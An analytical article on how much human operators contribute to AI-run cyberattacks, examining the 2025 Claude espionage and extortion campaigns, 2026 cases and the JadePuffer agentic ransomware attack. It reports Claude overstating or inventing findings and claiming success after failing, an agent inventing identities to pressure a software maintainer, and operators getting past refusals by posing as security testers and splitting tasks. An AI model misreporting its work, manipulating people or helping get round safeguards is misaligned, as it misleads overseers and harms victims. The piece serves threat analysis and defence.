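# What human operators add to AI misuse, and whether an autonomous AI system could supply it

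## What people supply when AI is misused

AI misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with the help of an AI system. People have used language models to write scam messages, develop malware, run influence campaigns and break into computer networks. Often the model only advises or writes code, but in a growing number of cases it also carries out the attack. In 2025, for example, hackers used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to run an espionage campaign. Anthropic links the hackers to the Chinese state and estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

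In cases like that, an AI system did most of the work in a serious attack, but people still contributed something. A system with harmful aims of its own might be able to do the same with nobody in charge, but only if it could obtain what those people contributed or manage without it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. The adversary in misuse is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, while in misalignment it is the AI system. DeepMind counts only cases where the system knowingly goes against the developer, but the term "misaligned" more commonly describes any system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misuse and misalignment can cause similar damage. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* lists the AI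 itself, rogue insiders at a laboratory and external hackers as possible attackers, separately or at the same time.

Misuse and loss of control call for different evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists three conditions for people to lose control of an AI system: it has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and it runs somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Propensity means what a system tends to do unasked. A successful case of misuse is good evidence of capability, but it is poor evidence of propensity, because a person asked for the behavior, and of opportunity, because a person set up the situation.

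Much of that setup work goes into software. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to act over many steps instead of only answering questions. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and a way to divide work. Reports tend to count the scaffold as part of "the AI", although in most of these attacks a person built or at least chose it. The scaffold matters a lot. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, and found that dozens of medium-risk operators used about as many attack techniques as the operator with the highest risk score, who stood out because of the scaffold.

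### Seven contributions

People contribute seven things to an AI-assisted attack, and two publications provide an example of each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is a skeptical essay on the same subject.

- Goals: someone decides what the operation is for and whom it hits. A Russian espionage group pointed its AI workflows at Ukrainian government bodies and makers of drone parts.
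- Decomposition: someone breaks a large task into steps that an agent can carry out one by one. One extortionist kept a file setting out the scope for each target, and a custom workflow parceled out the job from there.
- Error-catching: someone notices when the model is wrong. Two strains of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shared encryption flaws that came from a criminal chatbot's templates and that nobody had corrected.
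- Getting past refusals: a refusal is a model declining a request because of its safety training. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the operator went from Claude's refusal to live execution in 40 minutes.
- Infrastructure: an operation runs on servers, accounts, domains and access to a model. A French-speaking data thief used ten cloud machines to comb 1.8 million Android apps for leaked credentials.
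- Money: someone pays for what the operation cannot get free. Xanthorox AI, a tool that generates malicious code, costs subscribers as little as $300.
- Persistence: someone wants to go on after a failure. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and every one of them failed. (Security specialists also say "persistence" for keeping a hidden foothold in a network, which is a different thing.)

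These contributions overlap. Money buys infrastructure, and a good scaffold does some of the decomposition and error-catching. People can also contribute in advance, so an operation that runs unattended may still depend on their earlier work. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose search for software vulnerabilities kept running while its operators were away, and notes that the human behind the Russian operation stepped in mainly to refine the instructions that drove the workflows.

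### Three levels of goal

"The AI chose its target" can describe very different events, because a goal has levels. The highest level is the ultimate purpose, such as making money, gathering intelligence or taking revenge. The next is the choice of target, followed by the choice of next step, such as which machine to try after failing to break into the last one.

In the Chinese-speaking group's operation, people set the purpose throughout, while software picked some of the targets and agents picked many of the steps. The group wanted intelligence on foreign governments, among other things, and specified which types of organization its reconnaissance workflow should start with. Each round of scanning then added targets for the next.

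*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper, describes scenarios in which civilians join in cyberattacks. In one, a volunteer chooses the target, drafts the code with a model's help and launches the attack. In the most automated scenario, the person only selects a target, specifies a goal and presses start, and the system generates the operative decisions after the person has left. The same division holds even in this scenario, since the person still supplies the purpose and the target.

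Reports that an AI "chose" something often refer only to the target or the next step. An instruction as loose as "find data worth selling" still leaves the system a lot to decide, and Anthropic finds that operators who give such instructions often don't understand the network they are robbing. But a misaligned system would have to supply the ultimate purpose itself, and skill at choosing steps isn't evidence that it has one.

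### Four ways to make good a missing contribution

Suppose the operator vanishes. Each of the seven contributions then goes missing, and there are four ways in which a system might cope.

An AI system might break down tasks and catch errors itself. In the Chinese-speaking group's operation, a lead agent divided reconnaissance into pieces and assigned them to subagents without a person in the loop. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had flagged their malware and reworked it until none did, a narrow but useful form of error-catching.

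Human operators have to persuade a model to help with misuse because it is trained to refuse. An autonomous system that already pursues a harmful aim might not need persuading, though safety training could still keep it from taking particular steps, and any other model it delegates to could also refuse.

An autonomous AI system might already have the opportunity to cause harm through its deployment. Bengio and colleagues single out access (internet connections, cloud computing, other software) and permissions (authority to run code, move money or open accounts). An agent that manages a company's cloud servers has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. Misuse cases can therefore understate the risk, because a criminal outside the company has to steal a password or rent a server, and may fail, while the company's own agent could start with both.

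An autonomous AI system might also get the contribution from others, by theft, payment or persuasion. Theft has ample precedent among human operators. One hacktivist, for example, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to AI services, so that other people paid for the computing. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) sets out what an agent with a crypto wallet could buy, including stolen credentials, hackers' services and computing power on which to install copies of itself, but it describes no actual purchases. Persuasion would still involve a human contribution, but from someone who doesn't know what it is for. In one test, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a software project into approving its code.

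A system that could supply its own money and infrastructure would come close to the definition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which describes an AI system that acquires and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself across infrastructures, and has no fixed human sponsor. Once its revenue covers computing, storage and software services, it no longer needs a subsidy. The paper offers a definition and a design but leaves open whether any system meets the definition.

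### Share of work and necessity

A person's share of the working time doesn't show whether their contribution was necessary, or whether it had to come from them. If three movers spend nine hours carrying a family's furniture to a new apartment and the landlord spends ten seconds handing over the key, the landlord contributes about a hundredth of one percent of the working time. Without the key, the furniture would stay in the van, but a spare key left under the mat would have worked just as well.

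Economists have a model for the first half of this. Michael Kremer published it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, the economist David Autor sums it up: if any one step in the chain fails, the whole process fails. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to machines that take over human tasks, and conclude that the thing to study is the structure of bottlenecks and not the average task. In the model of Gans and Goldfarb the qualities of the tasks multiply:

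output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If nine of ten tasks have a quality of 1 and the last has a quality of 0.1, their average quality is 0.91, which makes the job look nearly done, but the product is 0.1.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that agents in hacking competitions were very good at fast exploration and repetitive work but got stuck in loops, repeating commands long after the evidence showed they weren't working. Light human intervention could get them out. Often the most effective arrangement was for the agent to do most of the work and a person to supervise sparingly, which takes very little of the person's time.

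The multiplication describes only a single chain, however, and attackers can start many. If an unsupervised agent succeeds one time in ten and tries thirty targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. If all thirty share the same flaw, they may be no more likely to succeed than one. For an attacker who doesn't care which target is breached, a person who rescues stuck agents is therefore a convenience, though that person may be indispensable when the target is one particular ministry. Contributions that every attempt depends on, such as a purpose or access to a model, remain bottlenecks however many targets there are.

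Some published measures are not designed to show whether every component is necessary. The traditional equation for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues instead add the components of their measure, because they want to flag a worrying user even when one component is absent. They accept that their scores therefore do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

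A figure like 80 to 90 percent therefore doesn't show whether the operators were essential or a formality. Finding out requires looking at what happens when nobody does the operators' part.

### What each kind of source can see

Most of the evidence comes from people who saw one side of an operation.

An AI laboratory can read in its own model's logs what the operator asked for and what the model did in reply, which makes its records the best available on decomposition and refusals. It can't see work done elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only what happens on Claude, and some of the operators it has caught also used other companies' models. Stolen keys also obscure who the operator is, because the traffic appears under the name of the key's rightful owner. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, meaning the spread from one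 machine to others inside a network. The operators behind the other 778 may have done that part by hand or with another model, or they may never have got into a network.

Laboratories also choose what to publish. The 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to classify. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the study year, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they are decent evidence of what is possible but poor evidence of how common it is.

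A victim's defenders see the commands that reached their machines but not the instructions behind them, so a person typing quickly with good scripts, an agent awaiting approval at every stage, and an agent acting on its own can leave similar traces. A very fast attack was probably automated, but its speed doesn't show who picked the victim. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) adds that when an operation moves among many short-lived machines, any one of them may hold evidence of only part of it. CSIS warns that AI-written code and text can remove the habits of style that analysts have relied on to recognize the people responsible.

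Attackers sometimes leave one of their own servers open. The French-speaking data thief exposed the address of a staging machine, along with several access credentials. Such a server may hold both saved instructions and the commands that followed from them, so an investigator can see part of what the operator asked for and part of what was done. The Chinese-speaking group, for example, stored target lists and standing instructions between sessions. The server won't show what the operator typed on another computer, agreed aloud or deleted before it was found. Careless operators are probably overrepresented in this evidence.

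Researchers who run a controlled test can record everything, including prompts and commands. But they usually supply the task, tools and servers, so they can't learn from the record how a system would have obtained those on its own.

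## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning the accounts behind it. It calls the group responsible GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it catches abusing AI). The group had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

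The group developed little new technology. It used standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote a scaffold, which Anthropic calls a framework, to connect them to Claude.

### What people did in each phase

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. People did most of the work in the first phase, choosing the targets and getting Claude to cooperate. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and presented the attack as a defensive test.

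Claude handled reconnaissance almost alone, on several targets at once. In one network, it mapped the internal layout and identified the databases and other high-value systems. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude had to wait for a person to review its list of assets before testing them.

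In the third phase, Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and checked that the code would work. It then wrote up its findings and waited at an approval point, where an operation stops until a person decides whether it should continue. Once an operator approved, Claude broke in.

In the fourth phase, the attack spread through the victim's network. Claude collected passwords and certificates and worked out which systems each of them opened. Anthropic gives two versions of the operators' role. In one, they authorized the use of stolen credentials to reach further machines. In the other, they only reviewed the credentials and authorized access to particularly sensitive systems, which would have let Claude move through much of a network without human approval.

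Operators also had the final say over what to steal. In Anthropic's example of this fifth phase, however, the operator approves the final selection only after Claude has logged in to a database, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value.

The last phase, documentation, needed no human operator. Claude kept notes as it worked, which let one operator take over from another, and Anthropic has some evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. In its announcement of the case, Anthropic estimates that each campaign took perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

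### How large the human share was

Anthropic's full report puts times on two stretches of work. In the first, which runs from scanning a target to exploring its network from inside, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the second, the database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the clock is:

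human share = human time ÷ (human time + AI time)

In the first example, review takes between 0.8 percent of the total time (two minutes of review for four hours of AI work, or 2 ÷ 242) and 14 percent (ten minutes for one hour, or 10 ÷ 70). In the database theft, it takes 1.4 to 14 percent. Both upper figures combine the slowest review with the fastest AI work, which was probably unusual. If longer jobs took longer to review, the share would stay at about 3 to 5 percent in both examples.

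Anthropic's own estimate of the human share is higher, at 10 to 20 percent of total effort. The company doesn't define effort, but it may mean the number of tasks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described Claude's 80 to 90 percent as a share of the campaign's tasks in sworn testimony in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that in the remaining tasks, operators reviewed Claude's output and directed it. Counting tasks gives a two-minute approval as much weight as a three-hour scan, so it produces a larger human share than measuring time does. Graham also likened Claude's contribution to a ten-person team under one human manager, which makes the human share one in eleven, or 9 percent, by headcount.

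Other ways of counting would give other answers. Claude made thousands of requests, at the peak often several per second, so by number of actions the operators did next to nothing. (The announcement originally had "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later.)

None of these measures seems to include the work of building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system and took the most human labor. Suppose, for illustration, that it took 300 hours. That would be ten hours per target over 30 targets, more than Claude's working time in either of the timed examples, but only six minutes per target over 3,000. The human share of such a campaign therefore depends heavily on how often the attackers reuse their software, and a group that Anthropic stops after 30 targets hasn't had much chance to reuse it.

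The group's working hours also suggest that it depended on people more than the minutes they spent on it imply. According to CyberScoop, usage logs showed activity mostly between nine and six, none on weekends, and an apparent break for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks. Anthropic cites these habits as evidence of who the attackers were, but they also fit an operation that couldn't get far while its operators were away. A four-hour job that needs ten minutes of human approval can take all weekend if nobody is there to approve it until Monday.

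### Who broke the work into steps

Accounts of the campaign disagree about who divided the work into tasks. In its announcement, Anthropic says the attackers broke it into small, innocent-looking tasks, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques and campaigns, gives the same account. According to the full report, however, the framework used Claude to split multi-stage attacks into technical tasks and assign them to subagents.

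These accounts are compatible if they describe different levels of the work. People designed the overall sequence and added the approval points. The framework's code tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Within a phase, Claude divided up the work and chose the next step based on what it had found. In the fourth phase, for example, nobody had to tell it which password to try on which machine. The exact boundary between code and model is harder to determine because Anthropic's report doesn't include the framework's code or prompts.

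In this campaign too, decomposition both made a large job manageable and hid its nature, since each piece looked legitimate by itself. Graham testified that the operators also spread the pieces over many accounts, which ran separate copies of Claude and connected through a network that disguised where the traffic came from. They needed to hide the work because Claude might refuse it and Anthropic was watching for misuse.

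According to MITRE's entry, the operators used Claude Code for nearly every technique listed, from scanning to sorting the stolen data. In most of the exceptions, the operators supplied what the campaign needed by running the servers, obtaining the hacking tools and getting access to Claude.

### Findings that people had to check

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added in written testimony that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

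That much checking is hard to reconcile with the timed examples. Nobody can verify the results of a six-hour database theft in five to twenty minutes, especially when the summary itself may be wrong. Either the operators did more checking at other times, which the examples leave out, or they let many errors through, and Anthropic doesn't say which. Approval points are much more valuable if operators sometimes say no, but Anthropic also doesn't say how often they rejected a proposal or sent Claude back to try again.

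Some of the errors are also easier to catch than others. A false password fails as soon as someone tries it, and Claude's job already included trying passwords. A program could catch most mistakes of this kind. Recognizing that a supposedly secret document is on the victim's public website takes more knowledge, and deciding whether a real secret is worth stealing takes some idea of what the spies' superiors want.

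The approvals also involved choices unrelated to Claude's accuracy. Even if every finding had been correct, someone in a state espionage group might still have wanted to decide whether to break into a foreign ministry that week. Anthropic's account doesn't separate these choices from checks on Claude's findings, so it doesn't show how many of the four to six decisions a more accurate model would have made unnecessary.

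### The dispute over the 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic bases its estimate of Claude's autonomy on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. It also notes that Claude read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that software carried out the tactical work, but weaker evidence about what the human operators contributed, because an operator's decision may appear in the log as a single word.

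Outside researchers complained that they couldn't check any of it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as server addresses and file signatures, that defenders use to recognize an attacker. Beaumont also noted that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied, in the same CyberScoop article, that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has sharing agreements, but didn't want to publish them. That answers part of the complaint, since indicators can help a defender confirm that an intrusion took place, but a server address wouldn't show whether a person or a model planned the next move.

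Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated and how often people had had to step in. The answers would help in assessing the figure. The comparison with standard tools matters because Claude relied on them so much. A network scan takes a while whoever starts it, so some of the hours attributed to Claude were probably spent waiting for a scanner.

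Academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were also divided. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen found the 90 percent figure hard to believe because chaining the phases of a complex attack without human validation remains difficult, and because ordinary scripts could save a similar amount of work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details rang true but the autonomy was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought it was newsworthy that an AI system had largely orchestrated them, with people assisting it instead of the other way round.

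Much of this disagreement concerns the number and the word "autonomous". Mitrokotsa describes a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. Anthropic's full report describes much the same thing, although its executive summary refers to an attack "largely executed without human intervention". Klein told CyberScoop that a human operator was still necessary and that this was why Anthropic hadn't called the campaign fully automatic. The critics have a stronger point about the evidence, because Anthropic is the only source for both the numerator and the denominator of that number.

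Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could have used a private model. Saade argued that using Claude practically ensured that an American company would catch the group, so perhaps it wanted the US government to see what it could do. Graham gave Congress a simpler explanation, that the attackers used an American model because American models were the best. If Saade is right, the operators had a purpose they never needed to tell Claude, and Anthropic's logs could contain every command without revealing that purpose.

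### The extortion campaign of mid-2025

Anthropic presents GTG-1002 as an escalation from an extortion campaign it had uncovered a few months earlier. In that campaign, a criminal called GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, in about a month. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid ransoms ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

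The criminal directed Claude more closely than the spies did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes Claude helping in real time during break-ins, guided by a file of standing instructions. The file contained a cover story about authorized security tests, the criminal's preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. In November, Anthropic wrote that people in this earlier campaign had remained "very much in the loop".

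But the criminal left some large decisions to Claude. It chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote threats tailored to each victim. Anthropic calls some of these decisions strategic. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Klein told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

The August and November descriptions can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because how often a person steps in is separate from which decisions the person keeps. The extortionist was often at the keyboard and still let Claude decide how much to demand. The spies stepped in only a few times per target but kept the decisions about whether to break in and what to take. Their aims probably explain some of this difference. An extortionist can use almost any stolen file that frightens the victim into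 paying, whereas an intelligence service wants particular information and has to consider the consequences of being caught in the wrong network.

### The same operating model in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals acting alone. Publicly available frameworks now reproduced much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002's operators had built for themselves, and several of the groups used those frameworks or versions of them. People still had to write the software, but the attackers no longer had to write it themselves.

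According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, state hackers have lost the skill advantage that used to set them apart from lone criminals. Anthropic argues that the main difference between the two is now intent. On that view, human operators' skill matters less than it did, but their goals matter as much as before.

The Russian espionage group mentioned earlier, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, shows how far the division of labor between human operators and AI had shifted. Its activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. It also broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach guests connected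 with Ukraine.

GTG-20006 had agents do much of its infrastructure work. The agents researched and registered internet domains, presumably with the group's money, and configured the servers that sent its phishing emails, which trick people into giving up access to their accounts. Other workflows sent the emails and checked whether recipients fell for them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

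Agents also did the malware rebuilding mentioned earlier. Espionage groups have traditionally relied on people to rebuild their tools whenever security companies learned to detect them. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

People refined the workflows and still made each targeting decision. Refining workflows differs from the job of GTG-1002's operators, who approved individual steps in an attack, because an improved workflow changes every later attack. Microsoft's own report on the hotel Wi-Fi method, published in July 2026, provides some outside evidence for this case, but it covers the theft and the delivery of malware, so Anthropic is still the only source for the division of labor.

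Attackers had meanwhile started to build error checks into their software. The extortionist with a scope file for each target ran a workflow that retested every finding for working access before adding it to a report. The Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence for the vulnerabilities they reported, and tested its attack code on laboratory copies of the products. A French-speaking hacktivist had subagents vet the findings of different AI models. These checks work well against the false passwords of 2025, because a program can test a password, but they are less help in judging what a stolen document is worth.

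Some of these operations ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. In one, an affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. Mitrokotsa's doubt that attackers could chain complex phases without human validation now looks wrong, though the newer cases don't show whether the 2025 figure was right.

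Even in the most automated cases, Anthropic found that people were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. It describes these as the decisions that matter most to the operators, which suggests that people kept control of them at least partly by choice. This does not establish how well the agents would have made those decisions. Greater autonomy also did not reliably mean greater harm. In several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic reported in 2026, a person directed every step.

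## The JadePuffer ransomware attack

In late June 2026, an attacker broke into a server that ran software for building AI applications, then moved to another organization's database server, encrypted its settings and deleted whole databases. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded the commands and concluded that a language model had written and sent them. Michael Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Sysdig's report, describes the attack as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

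The attack was a first only for ransomware, because Sysdig had already observed an AI agent at work in another intrusion on May 10. That intrusion went from a hacked programming notebook to a copy of an internal database in less than an hour. The notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an August episode with Clark as a guest, more cautiously call the ransomware case "one of the first".

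### From the first server to the database

The first server ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. The installed version had a known flaw, fixed in newer versions, that let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. The agent used this flaw to search the server for anything that might give it access to other systems, including keys to AI services, cloud logins, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It copied Langflow's database, read the copies and deleted them. It found a storage system on the internal network that still had its default password. It also scheduled a job to contact the attacker's server every half hour.

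The real target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to the database with the password for its most powerful account, tried several known weaknesses in Nacos at once and created an administrator account for itself. It then spent about eight minutes testing whether it could get from the database into the underlying machine, cleaned up after itself and left a marker showing it had finished.

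It then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email contact. Two minutes later it revised the note to give the exact number of items. Finally it deleted entire databases, with comments in its code on which offered the best return and which was the largest. Clark acknowledges that none of the individual techniques was new.

### Evidence that a model was in control

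A skilled person could have typed such commands, or a fixed script could have sent them. Sysdig's evidence has to rule out both.

The attack code was full of plain-language notes on the purpose of each step. Models add such notes by default, but people rarely write them in commands they will use only once. The notes are good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could have pasted it in piece by piece. That is unlikely, because the agent ran more than 600 distinct, purposeful commands in a short period.

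Sysdig's most precise evidence is a failed login. The agent had created its administrator account in Nacos, but its attempt to log in 12 seconds later failed. Clark thinks the agent had probably stored a blank password by accident because a program it relied on was missing. Twelve seconds after the failure, the agent was testing two possible causes at once. At 31 seconds, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it by a different method, with a simpler password. The new login worked 11 seconds later.

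The agent corrected other mistakes in the same way, whereas a script that simply repeated the failed commands would have failed again. When a storage system returned data in an unexpected format, the agent's next command read that format. When the database blocked a deletion because other data depended on the item, the agent lifted the restriction, deleted the item and put the restriction back.

Sysdig's remaining behavioral evidence is the agent's response to a piece of text planted on the target. In sessions weeks apart, the agent read the text and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood it. Clark doesn't reveal the text or the action, so outsiders can't judge how convincing this evidence is.

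Planted text and response times are established ways to detect AI attackers, and *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes a network of decoy servers that used both. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) explains why response time alone isn't enough. Human testers needed several seconds to respond, but most of the bots that attacked the decoys answered in under 1.7 seconds, so a fast reply could come from ordinary software as easily as from a model. JadePuffer's pauses were much longer, at 12 and 19 seconds. A person could type a short command in 12 seconds, so the argument from speed depends on how much the agent wrote in that time and how well what it wrote fitted the problem.

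Together, this is strong evidence that a model chose and wrote the commands. It is much weaker evidence of what the model had been told to do, because Sysdig never saw the model's instructions. Sysdig's report also doesn't name the model.

### Whether the first server was a decoy

Sysdig saw nearly everything the agent did on the Langflow server, probably because the server was a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to record attacks. Clark never calls it one, but somebody had planted text there for an attacker to read. According to the report, a file the agent saved also ended up "inside the jail", meaning a sealed-off environment, and in a log of captured material. The server still had the same flaw in July, after Sysdig had published its findings, by which time an ordinary owner would presumably have fixed it. Sekoia, another security firm, set up a similar decoy with Flowise, a comparable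 tool, and watched an attacker steal its credentials and try to misuse its AI agent.

But the database server was apparently real. Clark's report describes it as a victim's production system and blacks out the names of databases that held customer data. If the Langflow server was a decoy, the agent used a research machine to reach a real organization, and Sysdig's knowledge of the database server comes from the traffic that passed through the decoy.

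Decoys give researchers a better record, but they also make the attacker's job easier. Their builders deliberately leave a way in and perhaps some passwords to find, and nobody tries to throw the attacker out. The agent's success on the Langflow server is therefore poor evidence that it could break into a well-run machine. The database server was also badly protected, with its main account exposed to the internet and a default security key that anyone could look up, but many real systems are just as neglected.

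A decoy also catches only the attackers who happen to find it, so this case can't show how common such attacks are. When Clark spoke to the press in July, Sysdig hadn't seen the operation hit any other victims.

### What the operator supplied

Early coverage emphasized the absence of people, and The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) may well be right that there was "no human at the keyboard". In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, however, Clark explained that a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation, pointed it at its target, and provided both the server that controlled the attack and another for stolen data.

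The operator therefore supplied the target and the infrastructure, and almost certainly the purpose. The agent chose most of the steps and some smaller targets, such as the databases to delete. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, so its conclusion that a person chose the victim must be partly an inference. But the agent had a working password for the database server, which suggests that somebody had picked that server in advance.

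Sysdig didn't see the agent collect the password from the victim's systems, and Clark's report calls its origin unknown. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* lists finding the initial credentials among the things that, by Clark's account, a human did. That may be right, but the operator could also have bought the password, or an agent could have found it in an earlier session that Sysdig didn't record. In any case, the attack Sysdig observed doesn't show that the agent could have got into the database without the password.

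Less is known about the operator's other contributions. Sysdig couldn't see whether the model ever refused, or how the operator responded if it did. The sessions were weeks apart, so someone, or scheduling software that someone had set up, must have kept restarting the agent.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, thought that many reports overlooked the human operator. In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports Walton's complaint that people were using "JadePuffer", Sysdig's name for the operator, to mean the agent. Sysdig's own reports use the name both ways. Walton worried that this would lead people to blame AI instead of the criminals, and to believe that such attacks choose their own targets. In a separate case, an agent running on a DeepSeek model did choose its own targets, but there is no sign that the JadePuffer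 agent did.

### The errors that nobody caught

The agent encrypted the settings with a random key, which it printed once and never saved or sent anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have got the settings back even by paying, because nobody had the key to sell. (The agent evidently received the output of many of its commands, since it reacted to them, so a copy of the key might survive in the operator's logs. Clark's report mentions no step that preserved one.)

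A saved key would have helped only with the encrypted settings, because the agent had also deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that anything had reached that server. The victim was unlikely ever to read the comment, so it looks less like a bluff than like the false reports of success that Claude gave the spies in 2025. This time, though, the agent went on to delete the data, apparently without anyone checking that the backup existed.

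Even the Bitcoin address may have been wrong. It is the standard example of its type in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it appears many times in the text that models learn from. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and its owner immediately moves every deposit elsewhere. Clark says it is possible that the model reproduced the address from its training data and the wallet belongs to a stranger who collects whatever arrives. It is also possible, he says, that the operator gave the agent a wallet the operator controlled, whose address happens to match the example.

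Sysdig can't tell which explanation is right. But two people are extremely unlikely to generate the same Bitcoin address by chance, so if the address was the operator's own, the operator was probably the person who controlled the example wallet. A mistake seems much more likely, though a careless person could have pasted in the example as easily as a model could have reproduced it from its training data. Clark's report lists the address as evidence that a model ran the attack, but it supports that conclusion only if the model supplied the address.

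The attack could destroy a lot of data and still earn nothing. The agent needed access and working commands to destroy data, but to get paid, the operator also needed a wallet and something to give the victim in return. The operator might still have made some money, since a victim who didn't know the key was gone could have paid, and the operator could have corrected the payment address by email. But a cautious victim would have asked for proof first, and Sysdig soon announced that the data was unrecoverable.

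The agent repaired a failed login in 31 seconds but did not notice that it had thrown away the key needed to recover the data, which it was supposed to sell. This is probably because only the login failure produced an error message. The encryption worked, and nothing on the server would have flagged the lost key as a fault. The problem would have been discovered only when a victim paid and asked for the data back. To catch it sooner, someone had to compare what the agent was doing with the purpose of the operation. The spies of 2025 had approval points at which they could have done that, but JadePuffer's operator either had none or let the mistake through. A more capable model might have caught the mistake unaided, since it isn't subtle.

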